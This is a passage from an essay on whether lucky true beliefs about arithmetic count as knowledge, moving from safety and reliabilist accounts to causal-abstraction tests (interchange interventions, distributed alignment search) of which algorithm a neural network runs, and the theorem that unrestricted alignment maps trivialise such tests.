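Ball proposes that the relevant beliefs are answers to the same question. On the simplest version, a person's belief in a proposition is safe if she could not easily have had a false belief about whether that proposition is true. This excludes Nora's belief but not Sam's, since his calculator never displays that a number isn't prime. To exclude Sam's belief, Ball suggests a wider question, "Which numbers are prime?", to which "131,071 is prime" is a partial answer. He leaves open what makes a question the relevant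 one. He points out that safety theorists usually present safety as necessary for knowledge, not sufficient, so the simplest version is still informative even though Sam's belief satisfies it.

Hirvelä counts only the method's possible answers to the question that the person is trying to settle. Counting every belief the method might have produced would rule out some knowledge. In the county full of barn façades, a man looks at a rock and believes that it is a rock. He surely knows this, even though he could easily have used the same eyesight to form a false belief about a barn.

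We can also describe the method too narrowly. In a case adapted from Goldman, Tom unknowingly picks the only working thermometer from a box. He could not easily have gone wrong if his method is "using this working thermometer", but he very nearly did if it is "using a thermometer from this box". The second description seems right, because he was lucky to pick a working thermometer. But we relied on a judgement about luck to choose that description, and the safety condition was supposed to supply that judgement.

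### Reliability and competence

After giving up the causal theory, Goldman developed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The process doesn't have to connect the belief to what makes it true, so this view can apply to arithmetic without assuming that numbers cause anything. Nora's process is unreliable because a fair coin gives the right answer only half the time, whichever number she asks about.

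But a high proportion of true beliefs doesn't always show that a method distinguishes true answers from false ones. Suppose a calculator has the opposite fault to Sam's and displays "not prime" for every number. There are 25 primes among the numbers from 1 to 100, so it is right for 75 per cent of them. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so it is right for about 92 per cent of those numbers. It is more reliable over the larger range only because primes are rarer there. Someone who enters 91 gets the right answer, but would have got the same answer for 97, which is prime.

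Reliability also depends on how we classify the process. Using a calculator is a reliable way to get sums right, but using Sam's damaged calculator is not, and Sam is doing both. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. The same difficulty arose for safety in the case of Tom's thermometers.

Sosa's account of competence makes some of these choices explicit. He defines an intellectual virtue, or competence, as a stable disposition to reach true beliefs and avoid false ones within a certain field of propositions, in a certain environment and conditions. Good eyesight, for example, depends on the eye's rods and cones, on being awake and on having enough light. In arithmetic, the field might be whether numbers up to 100 are prime, and the conditions might include being sober and having time to calculate. If knowledge has to come from a competence,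 Nora's belief is not knowledge, because she lacks the disposition to get such questions right that someone who tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 has. These divisors are enough for 91 because any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 91 is about 9.5.

Sam's belief is harder to exclude on these grounds, since checking a calculator is normally a good way to use one's abilities. Hirvelä accepts that this kind of belief can come from a competence, but excludes it because the same competence could easily have led to a false answer. On his combined condition, a belief is safe if the person could not easily have reached a false answer to the question by the same competent method.

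Roland and Cogburn think that even safety and ability together are not enough. Sam's calculator is still broken, but a benevolent demon now makes it display the right answer to whatever he enters. Sam would have been right about any other number, so his belief is safe even in the method-relative form. Pritchard had added an ability condition because of a similar case, in which a man reads a broken thermometer and a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match it. Pritchard says the fit between belief and fact has the wrong direction there, because the helper changes the facts to match the man's beliefs. Sam's demon can't change whether 131,071 is prime, so he makes the display match the facts, which is the right direction. Sam also uses the same abilities as he would with a working calculator.

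It's not obvious that Sam lacks knowledge in this version. If the demon works out the answers and always passes them on, Sam is in a similar position to a pupil who learns them from a teacher, except that he doesn't know there is a teacher. The example is more convincing as evidence against the idea that Sam's own competence explains his success. Roland and Cogburn argue in a later paper, *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024), that Pritchard's newer account in terms of risk doesn't solve the problem either. They tentatively suggest that these cases may involve a failure in the believing itself, not a failure to avoid luck.

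### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane uses safety to answer Field's challenge to explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable. He points out that a true belief can be unsafe because either the facts or the belief might easily have been different while the other stayed the same. The mathematical facts could not easily have been different. So if our mathematical beliefs are true, as Field grants, and could not easily have been different either, they are safe.

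Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made our most basic mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable. Mathematical theories then organise those beliefs in the best way, and if our methods of choosing theories are also safe, so is our belief in the theories. He admits that this is speculative. Evolution most clearly favours correct beliefs about how many things there are around us, and extending this to beliefs about numbers themselves takes further argument.

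According to Clarke-Doane's more general principle, Modal Security, information that undermines all our beliefs of some kind does so by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. For example, learning that a pill has given us random beliefs about some subject undermines them because it shows that we could easily have had different beliefs, and so false ones. But if our mathematical beliefs are safe and at least vacuously sensitive, the principle implies that Field hasn't undermined them, even if nobody can explain their reliability in some further sense.

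This would be a limited success for the platonist. As Clarke-Doane acknowledges, someone might defend theological beliefs in the same way, arguing that they are necessary if true and that she could not easily have had different ones. Those beliefs could still be false and unjustified. Modal Security concerns only what can undermine beliefs that we have already granted are true and initially justified.

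The hardest case he considers resembles Sam's calculator. A machine classifies sentences as logically valid or invalid, and people have checked its earlier results. Its last five results are all "valid". We accept only these five and have no other beliefs on the subject. Then we learn from a trusted source that the machine was stuck, which seems to undermine our beliefs. But if the sentences are valid, they could not have been invalid, and a stuck machine could not easily have classified them differently.

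Clarke-Doane replies that the machine could easily have considered a different sentence. If it had considered an invalid one, it would still have said "valid", and we would have had a false belief about validity. Learning that the machine was stuck therefore does give us reason to doubt that our beliefs of this kind are safe. The reply works only if beliefs about validity form a kind and the belief about one particular sentence doesn't form a kind of its own. Clarke-Doane concedes that without a principled reason for this distinction, Modal Security may fail from the start.

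In *Knowledge Is Believing Something Because It's True*, Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin (2022) reject Modal Security and defend the account of knowledge stated in the title. Their account explains more directly why the news about the machine is troubling. The news shows that we don't believe the sentences are valid *because* they are valid. Clarke-Doane had anticipated a reply along these lines, and asks what "because" means. If it means only that the explanation of the belief implies that the belief is true, then a stuck machine that produces logical truths passes automatically, since every explanation implies every logical truth. Bogardus and Perrin's account does seem to identify what is wrong with the machine, but applying it to arithmetic would require a stricter sense of "because".

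### Explanation and responsiveness to truth

Carrie Jenkins (2006) proposes one such condition in *Knowledge and Explanation*. Roughly, a person knows a proposition if its truth is a good explanation of her belief for an outsider, someone unfamiliar with the details of her situation. Suppose an outsider asks why Nora believes that 91 is not prime. "Because it isn't" would be a misleading answer, as it leaves out the coin toss. The same answer seems acceptable when the believer has divided 91 by 7.

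This improves on Steiner's condition, under which 3 + 4 = 7 helps to explain a belief simply because all science presupposes arithmetic. It is harder to say why "because it isn't prime" explains the careful person's belief, since 91 did not act on her. Perhaps the outsider assumes that she has a normal ability to test small numbers, and so expects that she would have answered differently about 97. If so, the explanation is good because of the answers her method would have given for other numbers.

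Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gives arithmetic a more direct role. He suggests that people evolved to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because anyone who took the sum to be 4 would have died out, and that they would have died out because 2 + 3 really is 5. Clarke-Doane cites this as a plausible though debatable case of a mathematical fact explaining a belief. Even if this explanation is right, it explains why people have some general ability to add, and it would be a stretch to explain anyone's belief about 91 the same way.

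Linnebo (2006), in *Epistemological Challenges to Mathematical Platonism*, asks for an account of how mathematical beliefs respond to their truth. He imagines a Lucky Fool, who decides whether to accept each mathematical sentence by tossing a coin and always happens to be right. Competent mathematicians must differ from the Fool, and Linnebo considers a "boring" explanation of how. On this explanation, mathematicians have learned a theory and accept only what follows from it. The theory's axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so what mathematicians accept is true.

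The boring explanation shows that mathematicians would also get new questions right, whereas the Fool has only an even chance with the next one. But Linnebo thinks it doesn't explain enough. He imagines a Swamp Calculator, an exact copy of our best theorem-proving device that random physical processes happened to assemble in a swamp. It too would get new questions right, because it runs a good program, but it runs that program rather than a faulty one by pure chance. Mathematicians, by contrast, hold their theory for reasons that have something to do with its truth.

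Linnebo therefore asks for what he calls an external explanation. This means describing what mathematicians claim and how they decide what to accept, and then explaining why that is a good way to find out whether the claims are true. The explanation can use mathematics, just as an explanation of why eyesight is reliable can use what we have learned by looking. It doesn't have to be causal, but it has to include more than the fact that mathematicians consider their methods justified.

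A belief can respond to its truth only if we can make sense of its having been false. Linnebo suggests varying what a mathematical sentence means while keeping the numbers fixed. If "4" had meant 5, "2 + 2 = 4" would have been false, and mathematicians would not have accepted it. To extend this from sentences to beliefs, he imagines someone who sees Venus in the morning and calls it "Phosphorus", sees it again in the evening and calls it "Hesperus", and later concludes that Phosphorus and Hesperus are the same planet. This conclusion is necessarily true, since both names refer to Venus. But if the observer had seen two different planets, the names would have referred to different things and the observer would not have reached that conclusion. Linnebo makes what he calls a bold proposal that perhaps every fact involved in the truth of a mathematical belief also helps to determine the belief's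 content in this way. He admits that he has only a programme for showing this.

His suggestion excludes Nora's lucky belief. If "91" had meant ninety-seven, "91 is not prime" would have been false, but the coin would still have landed tails and she would still have accepted the sentence. Someone who understood the numeral that way and tested the number by division would have rejected the sentence. But changing what "91" means has the same effect here as giving Nora and the person who divides a different number to consider.

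### Varying the question

Several of these accounts vary the question. Pritchard and Ball consider other answers the person might have reached, Clarke-Doane considers another sentence the machine might have tested, and Sosa considers a competence that covers a whole field of propositions. We need an account of impossible worlds to make sense of the supposition that 91 was prime, but we can easily suppose that Nora had asked about 97.

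We can put this in terms of a function, a rule that assigns exactly one value to each input. Let the function assign "prime" or "not prime" to each whole number greater than 1, so that its value for 91 is "not prime". A method *tracks* the function over a range of numbers if it returns the function's value for every number in the range. We can then replace the impossible condition "if 91 had been prime" with an ordinary one: if the person had asked about 97, she would have answered "prime".

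Nora's coin gives the right answer about 91, but it has only a 1 in 4 chance of being right about both 91 and 97, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about ten numbers in a row. We could also show that the coin is unreliable by asking about 91 repeatedly, since its answers would vary. Repetition wouldn't reveal the fault in the calculator that calls every number not prime, because it always gives the same correct answer about 91, so we would have to ask it about other numbers.

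This approach sets a condition that some true beliefs about arithmetic fail, and we can test for it without supposing that numbers cause anything. The approach also explains why a belief can be lucky even though the fact could not have been otherwise, because the method can match the question by luck.

We lose any special connection between the answer and the particular fact. The fact that 91 is not prime doesn't cause the answer, and an account of how the person reached it needn't mention that fact. The condition also doesn't explain why the person has a method that tracks the function. It is no accident that division gives the right answers, since a correct proof shows that it must. But a person or machine may have come to use division rather than a faulty method by accident, as the Swamp Calculator did. To count that accident as a barrier to knowledge, we would have to add a condition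 on how the believer acquired the method.

Some necessary truths have no obvious set of neighbouring questions. Ball imagines a mathematician who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because of a coin toss. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. We can exclude her belief because the coin could have given her the other answer to the same question. But if some bad reason had guaranteed that she would believe the theorem, we would have to decide which other conjectures to ask her about. The axioms of arithmetic raise the same difficulty. The choice is much easier when the question is whether a number is prime, because we can ask the same thing about other numbers.

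Even then, we have to decide how wide the range should be. Suppose someone calls a number prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if none of these divides it, and uses this test to conclude, correctly, that 47 is prime. The test is right for every number from 2 to 48, and from 2 to 100 it is wrong only about 49, 77 and 91. As we include larger numbers, the share it gets wrong rises towards 4 in 15, because 4 in 15 numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and hardly any very large numbers are prime.

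If someone checks whether 47 is prime using a test that stops working at 49, whether he knows the answer seems to depend on which other numbers he could easily have had to test. If he was working through a list of numbers below 40 and then 47, and knew the test's limit, he was in no danger of error. If he was picking numbers up to 100 at random and thought that the test always worked, he might easily have picked 49. Hirvelä's proposal gives a similar result because the relevant questions depend on what the person is trying to find out. Hirvelä accepts that someone who hasn't narrowed down the inquiry has to do more in order to know. Two people can therefore do the same calculation about the same number, with only one of them gaining knowledge.

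Neither extreme is a good way to avoid this. If the range contains only the number in question, a calculator that always says "not prime" passes when we ask it about 91. If it contains every whole number, almost nobody passes, because people who divide by hand make mistakes and don't have time to test every number.

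## How causal abstraction tests which algorithm a network runs

Asking about other numbers shows whether a method gets those numbers right, but not what the method is. Someone who tests for primes by dividing by 2, 3 and 5 gives the same answers up to 48 as someone who also divides by 7. If we knew the second person also divides by 7, we could prove that her test is right about every number from 2 to 120, including numbers she has never considered. Similarly, if we found out which algorithm a network runs, we could learn about its answers to sums nobody has tried.

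Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a simpler causal model, in which matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned it into an experimental method. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be running and search for internal states that could correspond to its steps. They then alter those states and see whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researchers choose the algorithm first and then look for it in the network.

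### Two ways to add three numbers

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and mechanisms, which are rules for computing one variable's value from the values of others. We can write an algorithm as a causal model by giving each step its own variable. A network is already a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the weights determine how each activation depends on those in the previous layer.

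Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and always returns their sum. It might add the first two numbers and then the third:

S = x + y, output = S + z

Or it might begin with the last two:

T = y + z, output = x + T

Both algorithms return the right total for any three numbers, so we can't tell which one the network runs by giving it more sums. We can instead use an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value computed on one input, the base, with the value computed on another, the source. Let the base be (2, 3, 4) and the source (5, 1, 9). Both algorithms return 9 on the base. If we replace S with its value on the source, the first algorithm returns 6 + 4 = 10. If we replace T with its value on the source, the second returns 2 + 10 = 12. The same intervention on an algorithm that begins with x + z returns 14 + 3 = 17.

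| Sum computed first | Its value on the base (2, 3, 4) | Its value on the source (5, 1, 9) | Output on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| y + z | 7 | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| x + z | 6 | 14 | 14 + 3 = 17 |

To try this on the network, an experimenter needs an alignment map, a function that assigns internal states of the network to variables of the algorithm. She can then use activation patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, to copy the activations assigned to S from a run on the source into a run on the base. If those activations hold x + y, the network should return 10. If it still returns 9, they probably make no difference to the answer. If it returns 15, the source's total, they probably carry everything the answer depends on.

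One pair of inputs is not enough to test an algorithm, and some pairs cannot distinguish the two algorithms. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), for which the first algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The predictions coincide whenever x and z change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in about 7 per cent of pairs if we draw the numbers at random from 1 to 10. The method therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair.

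Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = (pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's) / (pairs tested)

An accuracy of 1 means that the two agreed every time. How good a lower score is depends on the task. If the only possible answers are yes and no, even a useless alignment map may score about 0.5.

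The experimenter changes which number the network represents, but not any fact about numbers. After the swap, 2 + 3 is still 5, although the activations that would normally stand for 5 now stand for 6. When she predicts that the network will return 10, she assumes that 6 + 4 = 10. The experiment therefore tests a causal link from the inputs through the internal states to the answer, but not any link between the answer and its truth-maker.

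Unlike the sensitivity condition, the experiment doesn't require an account of impossible worlds. We can say what the network would have returned if certain activations had stood for 6, because anyone with access to the network can make them do so. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), to have a particular causal structure is to satisfy conditionals like this one about the effects of interventions.

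### When a network implements an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an equation to say when two causal models match:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, H is the high-level model, such as an algorithm, and i is an intervention on L. L_i is the network after that intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables when it runs. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

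On the left side of the equation, we alter the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the alteration, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two models match if both sides give the same result for every intervention that ω covers. In the three-number example, i overwrites some activations with those from the source, ω(i) sets S to 6, and both sides should give 10.

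A constructive abstraction satisfies the equation by leaving out detail. We match each variable of the algorithm with its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and ignore the network variables left over. For each group, a rule converts the values of its members into a value of the matching algorithm variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks constructive abstraction down into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

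Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair match and then compares the two results. In a small network they built by hand, one unit subtracts the code for the first pair's second object from the code for its first, and another unit does the reverse. Both units replace negative results with 0. If the objects match, both units hold 0, and if not, one of them holds a positive number. The two units form the group for the variable "the first pair match", and the rule sets its value to "yes" when the units are equal.

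A translation, by contrast, redescribes a system in different variables without losing information. For example, we can give a ship's position by how far north and east of a port it is, or by how far north-east and north-west, and calculate either pair of numbers from the other. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, so we may redescribe the network's variables before grouping them.

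This can make the idea of implementation quite broad. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit that works out whether the first pair match and then computes the final answer from all four objects at once. The circuit never separately works out whether the second pair match, but we can infer this from the two results it does compute. A suitable translation therefore has a variable for it, and the circuit counts as implementing the natural algorithm. They are inclined to accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, but they recognise that many people would hesitate to explain the circuit's success in terms of that algorithm.

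Whether a network matches an algorithm depends heavily on which translations we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if translations are unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. Most researchers use only linear translations, such as rotations.

### Rotating the activations

A rotation can help because networks often spread one quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the network outputs "true" if the values of its two internal units add up to more than 1.8. The algorithm has one variable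 for p and one for q, but the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mix of p and q.

Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. If we set the algorithm's variable for p to its source value, the output changes to "true". If we guess that the network's first unit represents p, we give that unit its source value too. This changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, while the second unit stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and seems not to run the algorithm.

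But if we rotate the two values back by 20 degrees, we get exactly p and q. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate the values forward again. The units now hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm would. The first experiment failed only because we described the network's state in the wrong coordinates.

In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which rotation to try. Distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent, the method of small, repeated adjustments also used to train networks. A program swaps some of the rotated coordinates between many pairs of inputs and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the outputs match the predictions more often. In the original version, the researchers choose which layer to search and how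 many coordinates to assign to each variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network to do the task with two pairs of objects, and it was perfectly accurate even on objects that were not in its training data. They then searched for an algorithm with one variable for each pair and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00. When they instead assigned groups of whole units to the variables, the best accuracy was 0.60. The whole-unit map closest to the rotation they had found scored 0.73. An algorithm that only kept track of which object came first scored between 0.49 and 0.55, close to chance.

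These scores come from the same data as the search, so a flexible enough search might fit any network. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, which performed at chance on the task. The search couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the internal layer was vastly larger than the input, presumably because there was more random structure to exploit.

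A high score for x + y would not show that the network had already added the numbers at that point. If the activations held x and y separately, the swap would copy both numbers and a later layer could add them, again giving 10. To check whether the coordinates they had found held a computed result or only its inputs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched again within those coordinates. In the network for pairs of objects, no part of the coordinates for "the first pair match" held the identity of the first object, so the network seemed to have computed the relation itself. In BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some coordinates appeared to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But these coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word.

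### Tests on language models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each layer for x + y, y + z and x + z. In the early layers the three inputs were still separate, and by layer 11 only their total remained. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

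Even so, x + y fitted these middle layers only partly. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the whole total fitted every layer perfectly, but it is uninformative because it doesn't specify the order of the steps. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a single layer holds different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms, assigning inputs to informative algorithms that fitted them and the rest to the uninformative one. This combination described more inputs accurately than any single informative algorithm. There may therefore be no single answer to which sum the network computes first.

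An early application to a general-purpose language model used a task about prices. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. For example, with bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, it should say yes to $3.50 and no to $9.50. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would all have answered every question correctly:

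| Intermediate value | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds taken together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms beat a random rotation by about 0.4, while the last two beat it by only about 0.1, even though their scores look respectable on their own. This is good evidence that Alpaca checked the price against each bound separately, but the first algorithm is a less detailed version of the second, not an alternative to it.

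Wu and colleagues also tested whether the map would work on new questions. They found a rotation for bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 and used it unchanged for bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. The accuracy was 0.94 for the first pair of bounds and 0.95 for the second. A map also still worked, with an accuracy of 0.83, when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". A map that merely fit quirks of the original questions would probably have done worse. On an untrained model, the search found a map with an accuracy of up to 0.69, but the accuracy fell to 0 when they repeated these checks.

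A failed search would have been harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a linear search can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model might add 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and convert 14 into February. Or it might use modular addition, moving around a circle of 12 months to February without forming the number 14. Both procedures give the same answer. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about months, 92 per cent about weekdays and 97 per cent about hours.

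They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. For example, they took the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If they had found the right activations, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Such swaps worked over 95 per cent of the time when made just before one block of units in layer 18. Just after that block, swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points less accurate, while swapping the answer worked 100 per cent of the time. The model apparently combines the month and the interval in that block, but this result doesn't yet distinguish the two procedures.

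Feucht and colleagues moved activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. If the model had computed the number 14 for "six months after August", it should return 14 as the answer to an unrelated sum. In over 60 per cent of cases, it returned either the predicted number or that number plus 100, such as 114. It never returned a month. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, produced different numbers. If the model went straight to the right month, it would not need to distinguish these totals.

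The same experiment helps locate some of the model's mistakes. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and month 30 is the sixth month of the third year. When the model got a question about months wrong, moving the activations into a sum still produced the right total, such as 30, in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. The swaps alone don't show which circuit does the adding.

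### What an internal state represents

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria from Harding's earlier work for judging claims such as "some of Llama's activations represent the number 14". By these criteria, an internal state represents something in a task if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to do the task, and the state could misrepresent the thing.

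Activations carry information about x + y if they vary with it in a suitable way. Researchers can check this with a probe, a separate model trained to read a quantity from the activations. But a probe can read a quantity that doesn't affect the output, as Geiger and colleagues show with a simple network they built for the purpose. An interchange intervention gives better evidence that the network uses the quantity, because researchers change the activations and measure what happens to the answer.

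Neither criterion explains why the activations should be about numbers at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and explain what the states in between represent by how those states connect inputs to outputs. For example, activations might represent 5 because they depend on the numerals "2" and "3" and help determine an answer that we read as a number. This explanation doesn't require the number 5 to affect the network, but it does rely on the numerals having their usual meanings.

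The third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, is harder to apply. An experimenter can create a misrepresentation by making the activations for 2 + 3 stand for 6. It is less clear when a network misrepresents something in an ordinary run. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it gives 16 for 7 + 8. We could say that it runs the usual algorithm for addition and misrepresents this one sum. But we could also say that it runs an algorithm with a special rule that gives 16 for 7 + 8. This second algorithm would match the network perfectly, and under it the internal state that led to 16 would not be a misrepresentation.

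Strictly speaking, on Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, such a network implements the algorithm with the special rule, and interchange intervention accuracy alone would favour that algorithm. They suggest that we might still prefer the usual algorithm because it is simpler, and a habit of choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. We might also prefer it if the network belonged to a larger system that treated 16 as a mistake and tended to correct it.

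## How far the tests settle the algorithm

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm and an alignment map together, so a high score may result as much from the map as from the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows an extreme case of this, where the map can be any reversible function.

### A map for every algorithm

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. Texts are countable because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite set.
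2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
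5. The network already solves the task, giving the right answer to every input.

If these conditions hold, then for every algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention.

The proof constructs such a map. In a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and meets the assumptions, ordinary runs can put a layer into only countably many states, because the inputs are countable. The real numbers are uncountable, so the layer can be given new coordinates, each with a different value in every one of those states. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the input, and so to work out x + y, y + z or anything else an algorithm might calculate from it.

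Let the base again be (2, 3, 4) and the source (5, 1, 9), and swap one coordinate, so that it has its value for (5, 1, 9) while the rest keep their values for (2, 3, 4). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it translates back to. The algorithm that begins with x + y predicts 10, so we choose activations from which the network returns 10. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and since a small enough change to them doesn't change the answer, we never have to use the same ones twice.

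To match the algorithm that begins with y + z, we choose activations that lead to 12, and for the one that begins with x + z, activations that lead to 17. The network then implements all three algorithms, even if it only adds the numbers in one order or has stored all the totals. We had to work out that 6 + 4 = 10 to build the first map, so the network's agreement with the algorithm is no evidence that the network does this addition.

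The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, almost certainly meets the second assumption when its weights are random, if we ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer. The third can fail because a model's vocabulary may include words it can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

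Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that simple accounts of computation make it trivial for a physical object to implement a computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies to accounts that include this causal requirement.

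### Fitting untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some. They used a second, reversible neural network as the map and trained it by gradient descent. On their first task, the one with two pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the natural algorithm to the third layer of a trained network much worse than to the earlier layers. By itself, this result would suggest where the network makes its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

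They then tried networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. The most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't meet the fifth assumption. That makes the result more troubling, since the map must have supplied much of the ability to do the task.

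The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. In the second task, a sentence introduces two people and the model has to say which of them receives something. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested models of every size with random weights, and for each size they found maps that were essentially 100 per cent accurate. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training, but the algorithm could still be fitted to them, though less accurately than before training.

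The search failed for one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer from all the objects in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network preserved the identity of the first object but that the map was too small to use it. The searches for the other algorithms mostly succeeded. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to find the maps that the theorem guarantees, but this applies mainly to the algorithm that copies the first object.

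### The consequence for the algorithm condition

Neither paper draws a conclusion about knowledge, but one seems to follow from the theorem. The algorithm condition requires that a network produced its answer by running an algorithm that is correct for a domain containing the question. Suppose a network preserves information about whichever number we give it, but always answers "not prime". Some artificial settings of its activations would make it answer "prime", but no actual number does. None of the numbers from 90 to 96 is prime, so the network is always right on this domain. If it meets the theorem's other assumptions, then under a suitable map it implements division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 on this domain. Its answer about 91 therefore satisfies the algorithm condition, even though it would also answer "not prime" for 97, which is prime.

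Every question the network answers correctly belongs to some domain on which the network is always right, even if the domain contains only that question. So if we accept unrestricted maps, the algorithm condition excludes no lucky answer from a network that meets the other assumptions. Goldman's principle about logical connections made the causal condition trivial in much the same way.

If we fixed the domain in advance, the algorithm would add nothing to the requirement that a method track a function over some range. Suppose the domain has to include every number from 2 to 100. The network that always answers "not prime" then fails the condition, but it fails because it is wrong about 97 and the other primes, which we could have found out by checking its answers.

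### Linear maps

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't be adjusted separately for each unusual combination of coordinates. Each layer of the network for pairs of objects had 16 units, and just 120 numbers determine a rotation of 16 coordinates. The same 120 numbers have to give the right output for every base and every source.

But we need a reason to think that networks encode their variables linearly, and the tests can't easily provide one if they rely on that assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that later parts of a network can easily use information available through a linear map. They also know of no case in which a large pretrained language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, though there are cases in smaller networks. They cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to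 repeat lists of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol by the direction of a set of numbers and its place in the list by their overall size, so a symbol that occurred in two places could have the same direction in both.

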